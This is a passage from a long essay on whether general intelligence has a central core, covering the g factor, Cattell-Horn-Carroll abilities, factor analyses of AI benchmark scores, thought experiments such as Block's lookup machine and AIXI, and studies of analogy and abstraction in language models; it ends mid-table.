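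Other defenders of *g*, such as the psychologist Arthur Jensen, held that it was some property that affects every ability, like the speed of mental operations, and not an ability itself. Kovacs and Conway answer that the properties proposed so far explain too little. One promising candidate, the condition of the brain's white matter, explains about 10 percent of the differences in *g*.

### Many processes and a bottleneck

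Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlap but distinguish executive processes from those specific to words or shapes. Executive processes keep a person focused on a goal, update the contents of working memory and suppress habitual responses. A great many tests require some of them, whereas the more specific processes matter only on certain tests.

One of their examples is the number series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the possible answers. Most people think of 16, which is not an option, so they have to suppress it and look for a less obvious rule, such as steps that grow by two each time (2, then 4, then 6), which gives 14. A matrix puzzle uses shapes instead of numbers, but it may also require people to drop an obvious rule. On this theory, scores on the two tests correlate because both tests require processes of this kind.

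The theory treats working memory in the same way. Scores on different tests of executive control correlate only weakly, so Kovacs and Conway doubt that there is a single central executive. They attribute the high correlation between working memory and fluid intelligence to several processes that both require.

They also disagree with Thomson about how processes combine. In their model, a strong process can make up for a weak one only within the same domain, as when two verbal processes contribute to one answer. Across domains, the test-taker has to clear each hurdle separately, so the chances multiply:

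chance of a correct answer = chance of meeting the executive demands × chance of meeting the specific demands.

Take someone who meets the verbal demands of a word puzzle 90 percent of the time but the spatial demands of a shape puzzle only 50 percent of the time. Both puzzles make the same executive demands. The table compares the results of multiplying the two chances with the results of averaging them:

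| Chance of meeting the executive demands | Word puzzle, multiplied | Shape puzzle, multiplied | Word puzzle, averaged | Shape puzzle, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 45% | 90% | 70% |
| 30% | 27% | 15% | 60% | 40% |

When the chances multiply, the person's talent for words produces a gap of 36 points between the two puzzles if executive control is good, but only 12 points if it is poor, because most errors on both puzzles then come from poor control. Averaging would leave the gap at 20 points in both rows. Multiplication also means that someone with a 30 percent chance on the executive part can solve at most 30 percent of the word puzzles, even with perfect verbal ability. Averaging would raise that figure to 65 percent.

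Kovacs and Conway's theory would explain why tests correlate more strongly among people with low scores than among people with high scores, as Spearman discovered. It would also explain why a person's slowest reactions predict intelligence better than their fastest, provided the slow ones are lapses of control. But Kovacs and Conway define a test's complexity by how much it draws on executive processes. Unless researchers can measure those demands independently, they could explain any test's high correlation with *g* by saying that the test draws more on executive processes.

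The parts of general intelligence can still be necessary even if it has no single core. If the chances multiply, a task needs every process it draws on, including any that, like the runners' hearts, predict nothing because everyone has them. Kovacs and Conway give the example of colour vision in a matrix puzzle with red, green and yellow triangles. People who could not tell the three colours apart would have to guess among three answers, however well they reasoned, so the *g* factor depends on who takes the tests.

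### A map of human abilities

Anyone who thinks intelligence is a collection of abilities needs to list them. Most test designers use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy, which combines two older models. Raymond Cattell and John Horn separated fluid intelligence from crystallised intelligence, the ability to solve problems with knowledge and skills one already has. They added other abilities, such as speed and visual processing, but no general factor. John Carroll contributed the three levels, including *g*, after surveying many factor studies.

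Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, count about 16 broad abilities in the current model and pick out seven that researchers study most:

- fluid reasoning, which matrix puzzles measure;
- comprehension-knowledge, such as vocabulary;
- quantitative knowledge, such as arithmetic;
- reading and writing;
- short-term memory, as in repeating a list of digits;
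- visual processing, as in rotating a shape in the mind;
- processing speed, such as how brief a glimpse a person needs to tell two things apart.

The narrow skills within fluid reasoning include induction and reasoning about quantities.

The model describes which test scores correlate without explaining why, so people who disagree about *g* can still use it. Kovacs and Conway accept the broad abilities as real and treat *g* as a summary of them. They compare it to socioeconomic status, which summarises things like income and education but does not cause them.

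### Ten abilities and a score

Hendrycks and colleagues turned this model into a test for machines. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. For each of their ten equally weighted abilities, they describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, and two graders may arrive at different totals. Their own scores give a picture of 2025:

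| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | – |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | – |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction; working out an unstated rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and combinations of the two |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
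| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Making up facts; some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, parts of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

The working-memory scores depend mostly on which kinds of input a model can handle, not on how many items it can hold. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full marks for text, and the six points GPT-5 lost were all for sounds, images and video. GPT-5 also handled long documents better than GPT-4, but the test counted that improvement under reading and writing. A human who scored four out of ten on working memory would struggle with any complicated task, whereas GPT-5 got that score by handling text well and other inputs badly.

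Adding up the scores also assumes that strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not really believe. They compare intelligence to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. They warn that a system could score 90 percent and still forget everything it had just learned, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. Multiplying the ten scores, as Kovacs and Conway multiply probabilities, would give both models zero because neither could store new long-term memories. That result would be too harsh, since many tasks do not require such memories. Whether to add or multiply depends on the task, so no single formula can be right for general intelligence as a whole.

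Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions", in which systems use strengths to cover for weaknesses. A programmer may paste an entire codebase into the context window because the model cannot remember it from the day before, and a search engine may supply facts that the model would otherwise get wrong. The researchers consider these workarounds brittle and think the one for memory requires too much computation for work that takes weeks. But the workarounds help with many tasks, which is a reason to expect abilities to compensate for one another in machines in ways that they cannot in people.

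### Profiles from benchmark questions

A more direct approach would be to give AI systems the tests that psychologists give people. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain why the results can mislead. Human tests are short, which works for people because test designers can assume that everyone taking the test has the same basic abilities. A language model has also probably read many of these tests, or close copies, during training. A model that passes a test about what other people believe may only be matching it to similar tests, and may fail in a new situation.

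Prunty and colleagues therefore started from existing AI benchmarks. They collected 19,535 questions and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question required of 18 abilities. They then looked for the ability levels that best explained which questions a system got right. They dropped two of the 18 abilities, one of which was attention and inhibitory control, because the two models' ratings hardly agreed. Difficult questions tend to require many abilities at once, so they merged the remaining 16 into eight. As a result, neither attention control nor working memory has its own score.

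They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, most of them smaller models. All six had similar profiles, and scores varied much more between abilities than between systems. Average scores, on a scale where one point equals one level of demand, ranged from 5.6 for general knowledge, through about 4 for language and social cognition, to 2.0 for planning and 0.3 for object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight). The best systems stood out in planning and control. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.3 for planning, while the next best system scored 2.4.

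The low score for object permanence is striking because all adults have this ability. There would be no reason to list it in a model of intelligence built from differences between adults. But the scales for different abilities are not strictly comparable. A level-four question about memory may not be as hard as a level-four question about objects, so part of the gap may come from how the researchers defined the levels.

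The researchers also had to decide whether to average a system's abilities or let the weakest one determine the result. They tested plain averaging and four compromises that gave the weakest ability progressively more influence. The tests used 20 simulated systems whose abilities the researchers had set. The compromise they chose recovered those abilities somewhat better than plain averaging, with an average correlation between true and estimated values of 0.84 instead of 0.79. However, each simulated system followed whichever rule the researchers used to analyse it. The result helped them choose a method, but it is not evidence that real AI systems fail at their weakest ability.

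### One dominant factor across AI benchmarks

An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. If general intelligence were only a collection of separate abilities, one might instead expect some models to excel at mathematics, others at general knowledge, and so on. Ilić and Gignac selected 591 reasonably distinct models from a public collection of 3,862 and compared their scores on 12 tests. The scores all correlated positively, and a general factor accounted for about 66 percent of the variation, more than the 40 to 50 percent typical of people.

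Later studies have found even larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which analysed a recent set of leading models, puts the share at 79 percent. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, so whether two benchmarks test the same kind of skill makes little difference to how closely their scores correlate. Epoch AI uses this to justify its Capabilities Index, which places every model on one scale.

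*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, argues that one number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second, much smaller pattern, though it was only borderline statistically significant. Models with a lot of this "Claudiness", which is common in Anthropic's Claude models, are good at agentic tasks (in which a model acts by itself) but weaker at vision and mathematics.

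Not every analysis has found a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting results like these partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because comprehension correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51, and correlated factors could share a more general one.

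A single factor can explain most of the differences between models even when a model's abilities are very uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities. GPT-5 scored higher on seven and the same on the other three. A general factor would produce this pattern, but GPT-5's own scores ranged from zero to ten. Factor analysis compares models only with one another, so a weakness they all share equally, such as an inability to store new memories, does not affect the result.

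### Scale and training data as the common cause

Epoch AI points out that AI models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Similarly, among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured how much of the general factor comes from this trend. Across 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, the weighted average that best captured the differences between models accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. After he subtracted the rise in each benchmark's scores with release date, the share fell to 77 percent. Newer models being better therefore explains only part of the general factor, although 19 models are too few for a precise figure.

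Removing the trend does not remove the effect of scale, because developers release large and small models in the same month. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. In the study with three factors, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Training a larger model on more text tends to improve both its French and its chemistry, even if the two depend on different parts of the network. Scale would then be a real common cause of the scores, but it operates while developers build the models and need not correspond to any ability a model uses when it answers a question.

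Developers also train models on overlapping collections of internet text, Krakauer notes, and try to improve their results on well-known benchmarks. A developer with more money for data and testing can raise many scores at once. Psychologists who test people face less of this problem, because nobody designs each new generation of people to do better on the tests than the last.

None of this rules out a shared process. Larger models might do better on everything because they have learned some general method of reasoning. Krakauer looked for evidence in what remained of the scores after he removed the general factor. Advanced mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, as did school arithmetic with programming. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He took this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but removing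 the factor would produce almost exactly this average anyway. When five tests contribute about equally to a general factor, removing it leaves remainders that add up to nearly zero for each model, so a model that is above average on some must be below average on others. If the five remainders are equally variable, their average correlation is about −0.25, regardless of the models' abilities.

Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained for long reasoning. Its share fell from 92 percent among eight earlier models to 64 percent among four later ones. He acknowledges that four models are too few to establish such a change, and the 79 percent reported in *One Capability or Many?* suggests that the factor has not disappeared.

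Better evidence would come from experiments on individual models, comparable to studies of brain damage in people. If disabling one part of a network harmed its performance on every kind of task by a similar amount, without simply making all its output worse, that would point to a shared process. If researchers could instead remove a network's skill at spatial problems and leave its verbal reasoning intact, the general factor across models would look more like a product of how developers train them.

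### Whether human categories fit machines

The abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model come from tests of people, and an AI system's abilities may not divide up the same way. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists already use different tests for children and adults, and suggests that AI may need its own range of tests. It can also be unclear which ability a benchmark tests. Ilić and Gignac counted the HellaSwag benchmark as a test of fluid reasoning. In one of its questions, a woman with a bucket is chasing a dog that wants to avoid a bath, and the model has to choose the most plausible next event. A person might need to think about this, but a model that has read many stories about dogs and baths may only need to recall them.

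Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human categories by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model has more evidence behind it than any other model of human abilities. They also argue that evaluators should test the separate abilities that people have, because a system can complete broad tasks by working around an ability it lacks. They think these workarounds can mislead observers into believing that machine intelligence is too uneven to understand systematically. They concede that their list is incomplete, that the abilities depend on one another, and that other weights would be reasonable.

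This is a good defence of the categories as a test of whether a machine can do what an educated adult can, but a weaker reason to think that any general intelligence must have these ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, doubted that the human division between short-term and long-term memory applies to AI. If a system kept everything in one store that it could search and update, the ten-part test would count that store twice, under working memory and under long-term storage. One mechanism would then affect up to 20 percent of the total, and the two scores would correlate simply because both measured the same ability.

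## Whether a general intelligence could lack abstraction or working memory

Some people try to work out what general intelligence requires by imagining minds that lack a particular capacity. Readers on the forum LessWrong did this when discussing *A Nightmare for Eliezer*, a comic story that was online by February 2010. In it, an AI phones the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky at four in the morning to ask for help with its goals. Readers discussed how he could check that the caller was a machine, and one suggested asking for the 51st root of a 39-digit number. Another was amused that humans, by comparison, can hold only about seven chunks in working memory.

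A commenter replied that abstraction and analogy matter far more. This commenter could imagine general intelligence emerging "without anything much like our WM", but not without something a lot like our capacity for abstraction. Someone else asked why abstraction should count for more, since human thought could hardly go on without working memory. With its unstated premise filled in, the commenter's argument is:

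1. We can conceive of a general intelligence with nothing like human working memory.
2. We cannot conceive of one with no capacity for abstraction.
3. Whatever we can conceive of is possible, and whatever we cannot conceive of is impossible.
4. So general intelligence requires abstraction, but not a working memory like ours.

The third premise is false, because people can imagine impossible things and fail to imagine possible ones. Someone who has never seen Euclid's proof can imagine that there is a largest prime number, though there can't be one. Before Einstein, hardly anyone could conceive of two events being simultaneous for one observer but not for another. The commenter allowed that the second premise might reflect "a failure of imagination". Imagining a mind is better evidence that it could exist if one can also explain how it would work.

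The commenter also described abstraction as part of what "general intelligence" means, so the second premise is true only by definition. If general intelligence is instead defined only by the range of tasks an agent can handle, it remains an open question whether an agent could have it without abstraction.

### A machine with every answer in advance

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a conversational version of the agent with a table of ready-made responses. A huge team of programmers takes every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the stored conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth.

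Such a machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything, but it doesn't represent what any two cases have in common. "What is the capital of France?" and "What's the capital of France?" lead to separate entries, and nothing in the machine connects them. Block argues that one could extend the idea to a robot, because only a finite number of distinguishable sights and sounds can occur in a finite time.

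Block also considers how large the machine would have to be. He takes from George Miller an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them mean something. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Storing the conversations as a branching tree would avoid repeating their shared openings, but the tree would still be far too large to be practical. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, concludes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) that no memorising machine could pass a test of this kind. Block needs only the weaker claim that the machine is logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

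The machine could be an example of intelligence without abstraction only if it is intelligent. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of that person's intelligence. He suggests that the machine may lack abstract principles for solving problems and learning. If so, the machine is unintelligent because it lacks abstraction, which supports the LessWrong commenter.

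The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence. Someone who judges by behaviour alone and finds no fault with the machine's replies would have to call it intelligent. But even that person should hesitate to call it generally intelligent, because it learns nothing and never meets a task it wasn't prepared for.

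The programmers arguably did the abstraction when they judged which conversations made sense. But Block points out that the entries could logically have come into existence by themselves, so a very lucky accident could produce intelligent behaviour with no abstraction anywhere. An agent without such luck has to get its answers from experience.

### An agent with unlimited computation

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, can do unlimited computation but has no stored answers. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes and discards those that contradict its observations so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where *l* is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. It then uses these weights to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

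Suppose AIXI has observed a thousand flashes of a light that alternates between red and green. A program that stores the whole record needs about 1,000 bits, while one that alternates the colours might need 100. The second gets about 2⁹⁰⁰ times the weight, so AIXI predicts that the alternation will continue. If AIXI instead gave equal weight to every possible sequence of 1,001 flashes, it would learn nothing. Only two of those sequences begin with the thousand flashes it has observed, one ending in red and the other in green, so it would give each colour a probability of one half.

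An agent that learns must therefore treat some continuations as more likely than others before it has seen them, however much computing power it has. AIXI does this by favouring programs that capture what many observations share. This is one half of abstraction, and it lets AIXI generalise. The other half is leaving out what differs, which AIXI has no need to do. Its programs have to reproduce every observation in full, including the colour of the panel in each lift it has used. People ignore such details partly to save effort, but AIXI has unlimited computing power.

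AIXI is therefore a doubtful example of intelligence without abstraction. It is also impossible to build, because no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce an output, so no computer can carry out AIXI's calculation exactly. How short a program is also depends on the programming language, so whoever defines AIXI has to build in a view about which patterns are simple.

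### Agents with limited time and data

*On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) argues that real agents have to simplify as well as generalise, using chess as an example. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play superbly in about four hours, received each position as an eight-by-eight grid, along with the legal moves. A general-purpose robot would receive only camera images and could only run the motors in its joints. The same position looks different from another angle, in another light or with another set of pieces. Konidaris concludes that the robot could feasibly learn chess only by constructing something like AlphaZero's grid for itself. Nobody can supply such a description beforehand for every task, because the robot might also have to juggle or schedule a flight.

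Arithmetic supports him. An agent that can detect 100 yes-or-no features could face 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different situations. If it learned the right response to a billion of them every second, it would need about 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. If only ten features matter to the task and the agent can find out which, it has only 1,024 situations to learn.

The agent also has to simplify its actions. Konidaris describes a method that groups small movements into a skill by specifying where the skill can start, what to do at each moment and when to stop. A robot that he and his colleagues worked with had skills such as opening a cupboard. It learned from experience which facts mattered to that skill: that it was in front of the cupboard, that its arms were folded away and that the cupboard was closed. It could then plan using those facts instead of images and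 joint angles.

An apparent exception is a neural network that learned many Atari video games directly from the pixels on the screen. Konidaris thinks it probably succeeded at least partly because its layers turned the pixels into a more abstract description. The network still needed such a description, even though its designers did not have to program it.

An agent that copies what worked in the most similar past case would still need a form of abstraction, because its measure of similarity must ignore irrelevant differences such as lighting. If a robot compares images of a chessboard pixel by pixel, two different positions under the same lamp may look more alike than the same position under two different lamps.

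The argument assumes that the world has patterns to find. If the right response depended on all 100 features with no pattern, abstraction would not help, and no limited agent could learn the task. Abstraction can also slow learning when the skills are badly chosen. *The Value of Abstraction* (2019) claims only that agents with finite space, time and data can benefit from abstract representations. The numbers justify Konidaris's stronger claim for a wide range of tasks in a detailed world, but the weaker claim is safer for a single small task, because an agent could memorise the answers.

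### Vast memory with weak abstraction

In his 1942 story "Funes the Memorious", Jorge Luis Borges imagined a man who tried to live without abstraction. Funes, a young Uruguayan, falls from a horse and afterwards remembers everything he perceives. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the dog seen from the front at 3:15. He invents a separate name for every number, such as "Máximo Pérez" for 7,013, which removes the advantage of building numbers from ten digits. The narrator suspects that Funes was not very capable of thought, because to think is to forget differences. The story is not quite consistent, because Funes also learns several languages, which he could not do without applying the same word to many different things.

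Solomon Shereshevsky was a real person with a memory of this kind. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied him for about thirty years and found that Shereshevsky could still repeat some lists more than fifteen years after learning them. But when Luria gave him a table that began 1234, 2345, 3456, he memorised it number by number without noticing the pattern. He also had trouble recognising faces, because they changed so much with expression and light.

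Shereshevsky's case shows that a person can have an enormous memory without being good at abstraction. It doesn't show that memory interferes with abstraction, because his unusually vivid imagery might have caused both his memory and his difficulties. He was still capable of abstraction, since he worked as a newspaper reporter, a job that nobody could do without general concepts. Block nevertheless mentions him, as Luria's mnemonist, as an example of "an idiot with a photographic memory". One unusual man cannot establish how memory and abstraction are related in people, let alone in other kinds of mind.

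### A temporary store and a narrow one

The commenter's claim about working memory combines two ideas. A mind might have a temporary store that isn't as small as ours, or it might have no temporary store at all. The second idea is much harder to defend, because the right response often depends on information that is no longer present. If two people end their conversations by asking "What did I say first?", an agent that responds only to the current question must treat them alike. It will usually give at least one of them the wrong answer.

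Even Block's machine has to keep track of the conversation so far. It needs fewer than 5,000 bits, about as much as a paragraph of text, to record its place among 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The machine therefore does without abstraction but still needs a temporary store, which is the opposite of what the commenter found conceivable.

Bracket matching shows that some tasks need a memory that can grow. Suppose a machine reads a row of brackets once, from left to right, and must determine whether every opening bracket has a partner. It should accept `(())` and reject `(()`. If its entire memory has only four possible states, it must be in the same state after reading at least two of the five possible counts of opening brackets from zero to four.

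Suppose the machine is in the same state after a row of one opening bracket as after a row of three. If a single closing bracket is added to each, the first row is complete and the second is not. But the machine reads the same symbol in the same state, so it gives the same answer to both and gets one of them wrong. The argument works for any fixed number of states. With 20 bits of memory, for example, a machine has slightly more than a million states, so it can count about that many open brackets before it fails.

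If there are two kinds of bracket, as in ({}), the machine also has to store which kind it opened at each level. Each level then takes another bit, so 20 bits are enough for only about 20 levels. People need similar memory in language and planning, when they interrupt one clause or goal to deal with another and must later return to the first.

But the store can be outside the machine. A machine with fixed memory can match brackets at any depth if it can mark the row. It finds the first unmarked closing bracket, goes back to the nearest unmarked opening bracket, checks that they match, crosses both out and repeats. This needs only a handful of internal states. If the machine can move back and forth over the row but not change it, it still fails at some depth. The marking method is slow, since a row of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones takes about half a million steps instead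 of a thousand. Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation works on the same principle, with a small fixed controller and as much paper tape as it needs.

A temporary store is therefore necessary, but it can be inside or outside the agent, and the bracket argument gives no reason for it to be small. AIXI keeps its entire history and has unlimited space for its calculations. Although nobody could build AIXI, its definition exactly describes a general agent without a narrow working memory. This supplies the detail missing from the commenter's first premise, which relied on imagination alone.

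### Using long-term memory instead

Another LessWrong commenter suggested that experts come close to replacing working memory with long-term memory. The best-known evidence comes from a student, Steve Faloon. His trainer, Anders Ericsson, describes him in Nautilus' *Not all practice makes perfect* as about as typical an undergraduate as the researchers could have hoped to find. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) reports that he began with an average span of seven digits, read to him at one per second. After 264 sessions over two years, he reached 82 digits.

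Faloon was a good long-distance runner, and on the fifth day he began to code digits as running times. He remembered 3492, for instance, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. When a group could not be a time, he often made it an age, so 896 became a very old man, 89.6 years old. To recall the groups in order, he decided before each list how to divide it into groups of three or four digits and how to combine those into larger groups. He then attached each code to its place in that plan.

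His short-term store apparently did not grow. His span for consonants stayed the same, and he never put more than three or four groups together at one level. To test whether the digits were in long-term memory, Chase and Ericsson had him recite the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling a list. He forgot only the last group. With practice he could also recall nearly all the groups from an hour's session. Another trainee, who coded digits as dates but tried to hold her cues in short-term memory, did not get past about 18 digits, or four groups.

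A second runner learned Faloon's system and reached 68 digits, and *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two more young adults with average spans who learned to repeat 80 to 90.

Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended this idea in 1995 from remembering lists to skilled thinking. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory* (Delaney, 2018) explains that, in their theory of long-term working memory, experts learn to file new information quickly in long-term memory, rather than in a new kind of store, along with cues they can reproduce when they need the information. This would explain why most interruptions hardly affect a chess player's reasoning. In template theory, a rival account, experts fill in slots in large patterns they already know. In both accounts, long-term memory does much of what a temporary store would otherwise do.

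It is doubtful that long-term memory could take over all of working memory's role in people. Faloon still needed short-term memory to hold a few digits while he coded the previous group, and his performance fell by 35 percent when he had to repeat a spoken letter after each group. The skill also depends on familiar material. Chess masters recall real positions far better than beginners do, but have almost no advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. General intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks, for which an expert has no ready-made codes.

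Finally, someone can store information without being able to think with it. Delaney describes a woman with no experience of chess who learned in 50 hours to memorise positions, but in a form she couldn't use to play. These limits may be specific to people, who need hundreds of hours to learn to store one kind of material quickly. An agent that could write anything to long-term memory immediately, and retrieve it reliably, might have no separate working memory. It would still have a temporary store in the sense that the bracket argument requires.

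### Which kind of necessity

Abstraction is not necessary in principle for intelligent behaviour alone, because Block's machine could behave intelligently without it. If general intelligence has to include learning, AIXI suggests that it requires, in principle, a preference for patterns but not simplification. Konidaris's argument is about necessity in practice, where the case for abstraction is strong.

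Any task that depends on information no longer in view requires some kind of temporary store in principle, but not a narrow one. A narrow store might still be necessary in practice if generalising involves the trade-off that Frankland and colleagues describe, though the evidence about brackets and expert memory does not show that it does.

None of these arguments explains why some people score higher than others on intelligence tests, which is the remaining meaning of "central".

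## Whether AI systems abstract and draw analogies as people do

Konidaris argues that no agent with limited time and data can handle a wide range of tasks without abstraction. If this is right, AI systems that succeed at unfamiliar problems should abstract in some form. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the kinds of puzzles that psychologists use to study analogy, and by looking inside the models to see how they reach their answers.

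### The dispute over letter strings

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They wrote new matrix puzzles with digits in place of shapes, so the puzzles could not have been in the model's training text. In an easy puzzle, each digit might be two higher than the one before it, while harder puzzles combined up to three rules. GPT-3 received no worked examples. It did better on average than the 40 students, although the best student solved every puzzle. When GPT-3 had to produce the answer itself, its odds of being right were 1.88 times the students' odds. If half of the students solved a puzzle, GPT-3 would solve it about 65 percent of the time.

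GPT-3 and another group of 57 students also tried letter-string problems like those Hofstadter and Mitchell used with Copycat. The harder problems doubled the letters, reversed their order or replaced them with words. (If *pqr* becomes *pqs*, then "cold, cool, warm" should become "cold, cool, hot".) GPT-3 again did better overall, mainly because it did better on the simplest problems. Both scored lower with each added complication, and the types of problem that were hard for students tended to be hard for GPT-3 too, with a correlation of 0.70.

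These results cover only part of what people do in such puzzles. GPT-3 received the digits and letters as separate objects, so it had some of the same help as the Structure-Mapping Engine and did not have to work out which parts of a picture belong together.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that the methods could not show whether GPT-3 reasoned about new problems or relied on similar ones from its training. To make the problems less familiar, they shuffled the alphabet. Suppose the new alphabet contains the sequence *kwbfzt* and, later, *qahvgm*. If *qahv* becomes *qahm*, what does *kwbf* become? The letter *m* comes two places after *v*, so the solver should replace *f* with the letter two places after it, which gives *kwbt*.

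Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with shuffled alphabets and alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest type of problem, they collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from GPT models. They also checked separately whether the models could follow the new order. The models did worse when the alphabet changed, while people did about as well as before. An unfamiliar alphabet should have mattered less if GPT-3 and its successors had the general ability that the earlier scores suggested.

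Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled problems also require counting. To find the letter two places after *f*, the solver has to locate *f* in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting. They therefore tested GPT-4 with and without the ability to write and run short programs. People did clearly better than GPT-4 without programs but no better than GPT-4 with them. GPT-4 used the programs to find the positions of letters and worked out the rule itself. It made 50 errors on 120 problems, and 23 of the errors (46 percent) followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In Lewis and Mitchell's data, 39 percent of human errors were of this kind.

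The reply shows that a model can fail an analogy problem at a step that has little to do with analogy. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of counting, because the researchers told GPT-4 to give only its answer when it had no programs and let it reason at length when it had them. Some of the improvement may have come from the written reasoning. GPT-4 also didn't always count when it needed to. It got nine of ten problems of one type wrong because it treated the letters as one place apart without checking.

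### How a language model follows an abstract rule

Scores could not settle this dispute, because a model might reach the same answer by abstraction or by recalling similar text. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore studied what happens inside Llama3-70B, a model whose weights are public. They used the kind of pattern that infants of about seven months can detect in strings of syllables. The model saw two examples of a rule and had to complete a third:

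fig rug fig, cup sun cup, hat key …

The answer is "hat", because the rule is ABA. Under the rule ABB, it would be "key". The researchers chose the words at random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model answered correctly 95 percent of the time.

They found that the model does this in three stages. Each stage depends on certain attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel within a layer.

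1. **Turning words into variables.** In early layers, some heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it. In "fig rug fig", the last word matches the first. The heads pass on where the match is and very little about the word itself, so "fig rug fig" and "cup sun cup" produce nearly the same signal, which amounts to "this word is an A".
2. **Finding the pattern.** In middle layers, other heads look back from the unfinished example to the ends of the finished ones. Both of those ended in A, so the heads predict that an A comes next.
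3. **Turning the variable back into a word.** In late layers, a third set of heads looks for the word that plays the part of A in the current example, and the model outputs "hat".

To test this account, the researchers used pairs of prompts such as "fig rug fig" and "rug fig fig". Both end in "fig", but the word is an A in the first and a B in the second. They copied the output of particular heads from one prompt into the model while it processed the other, and the model shifted toward the answer that the first prompt's rule required. If those heads had represented only the word "fig", the copying would have changed nothing. When the researchers disabled the heads that mattered most in this test, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all the other heads in the same layers to produce the same drop.

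This is stronger evidence of abstraction than any test score, because it shows that the model represents what the examples share and uses that representation to answer. The abstraction is imperfect, since the signals for A and B still carry some information about the particular words. That may be why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The task is also very simple, since its only relation is sameness. Rutherford's analogy requires connecting attraction, mass and motion, and nobody has traced an analogy of that kind through a model in similar detail.

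Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked what makes a network develop such variables. They trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB problems, then swapped the internal signals for A and B. The table shows how often the swap changed the network's answer to the one the other rule required. A high figure means the network was using the variables.

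| What the researchers varied | Little variety | Effect of swap | More variety | Effect of swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
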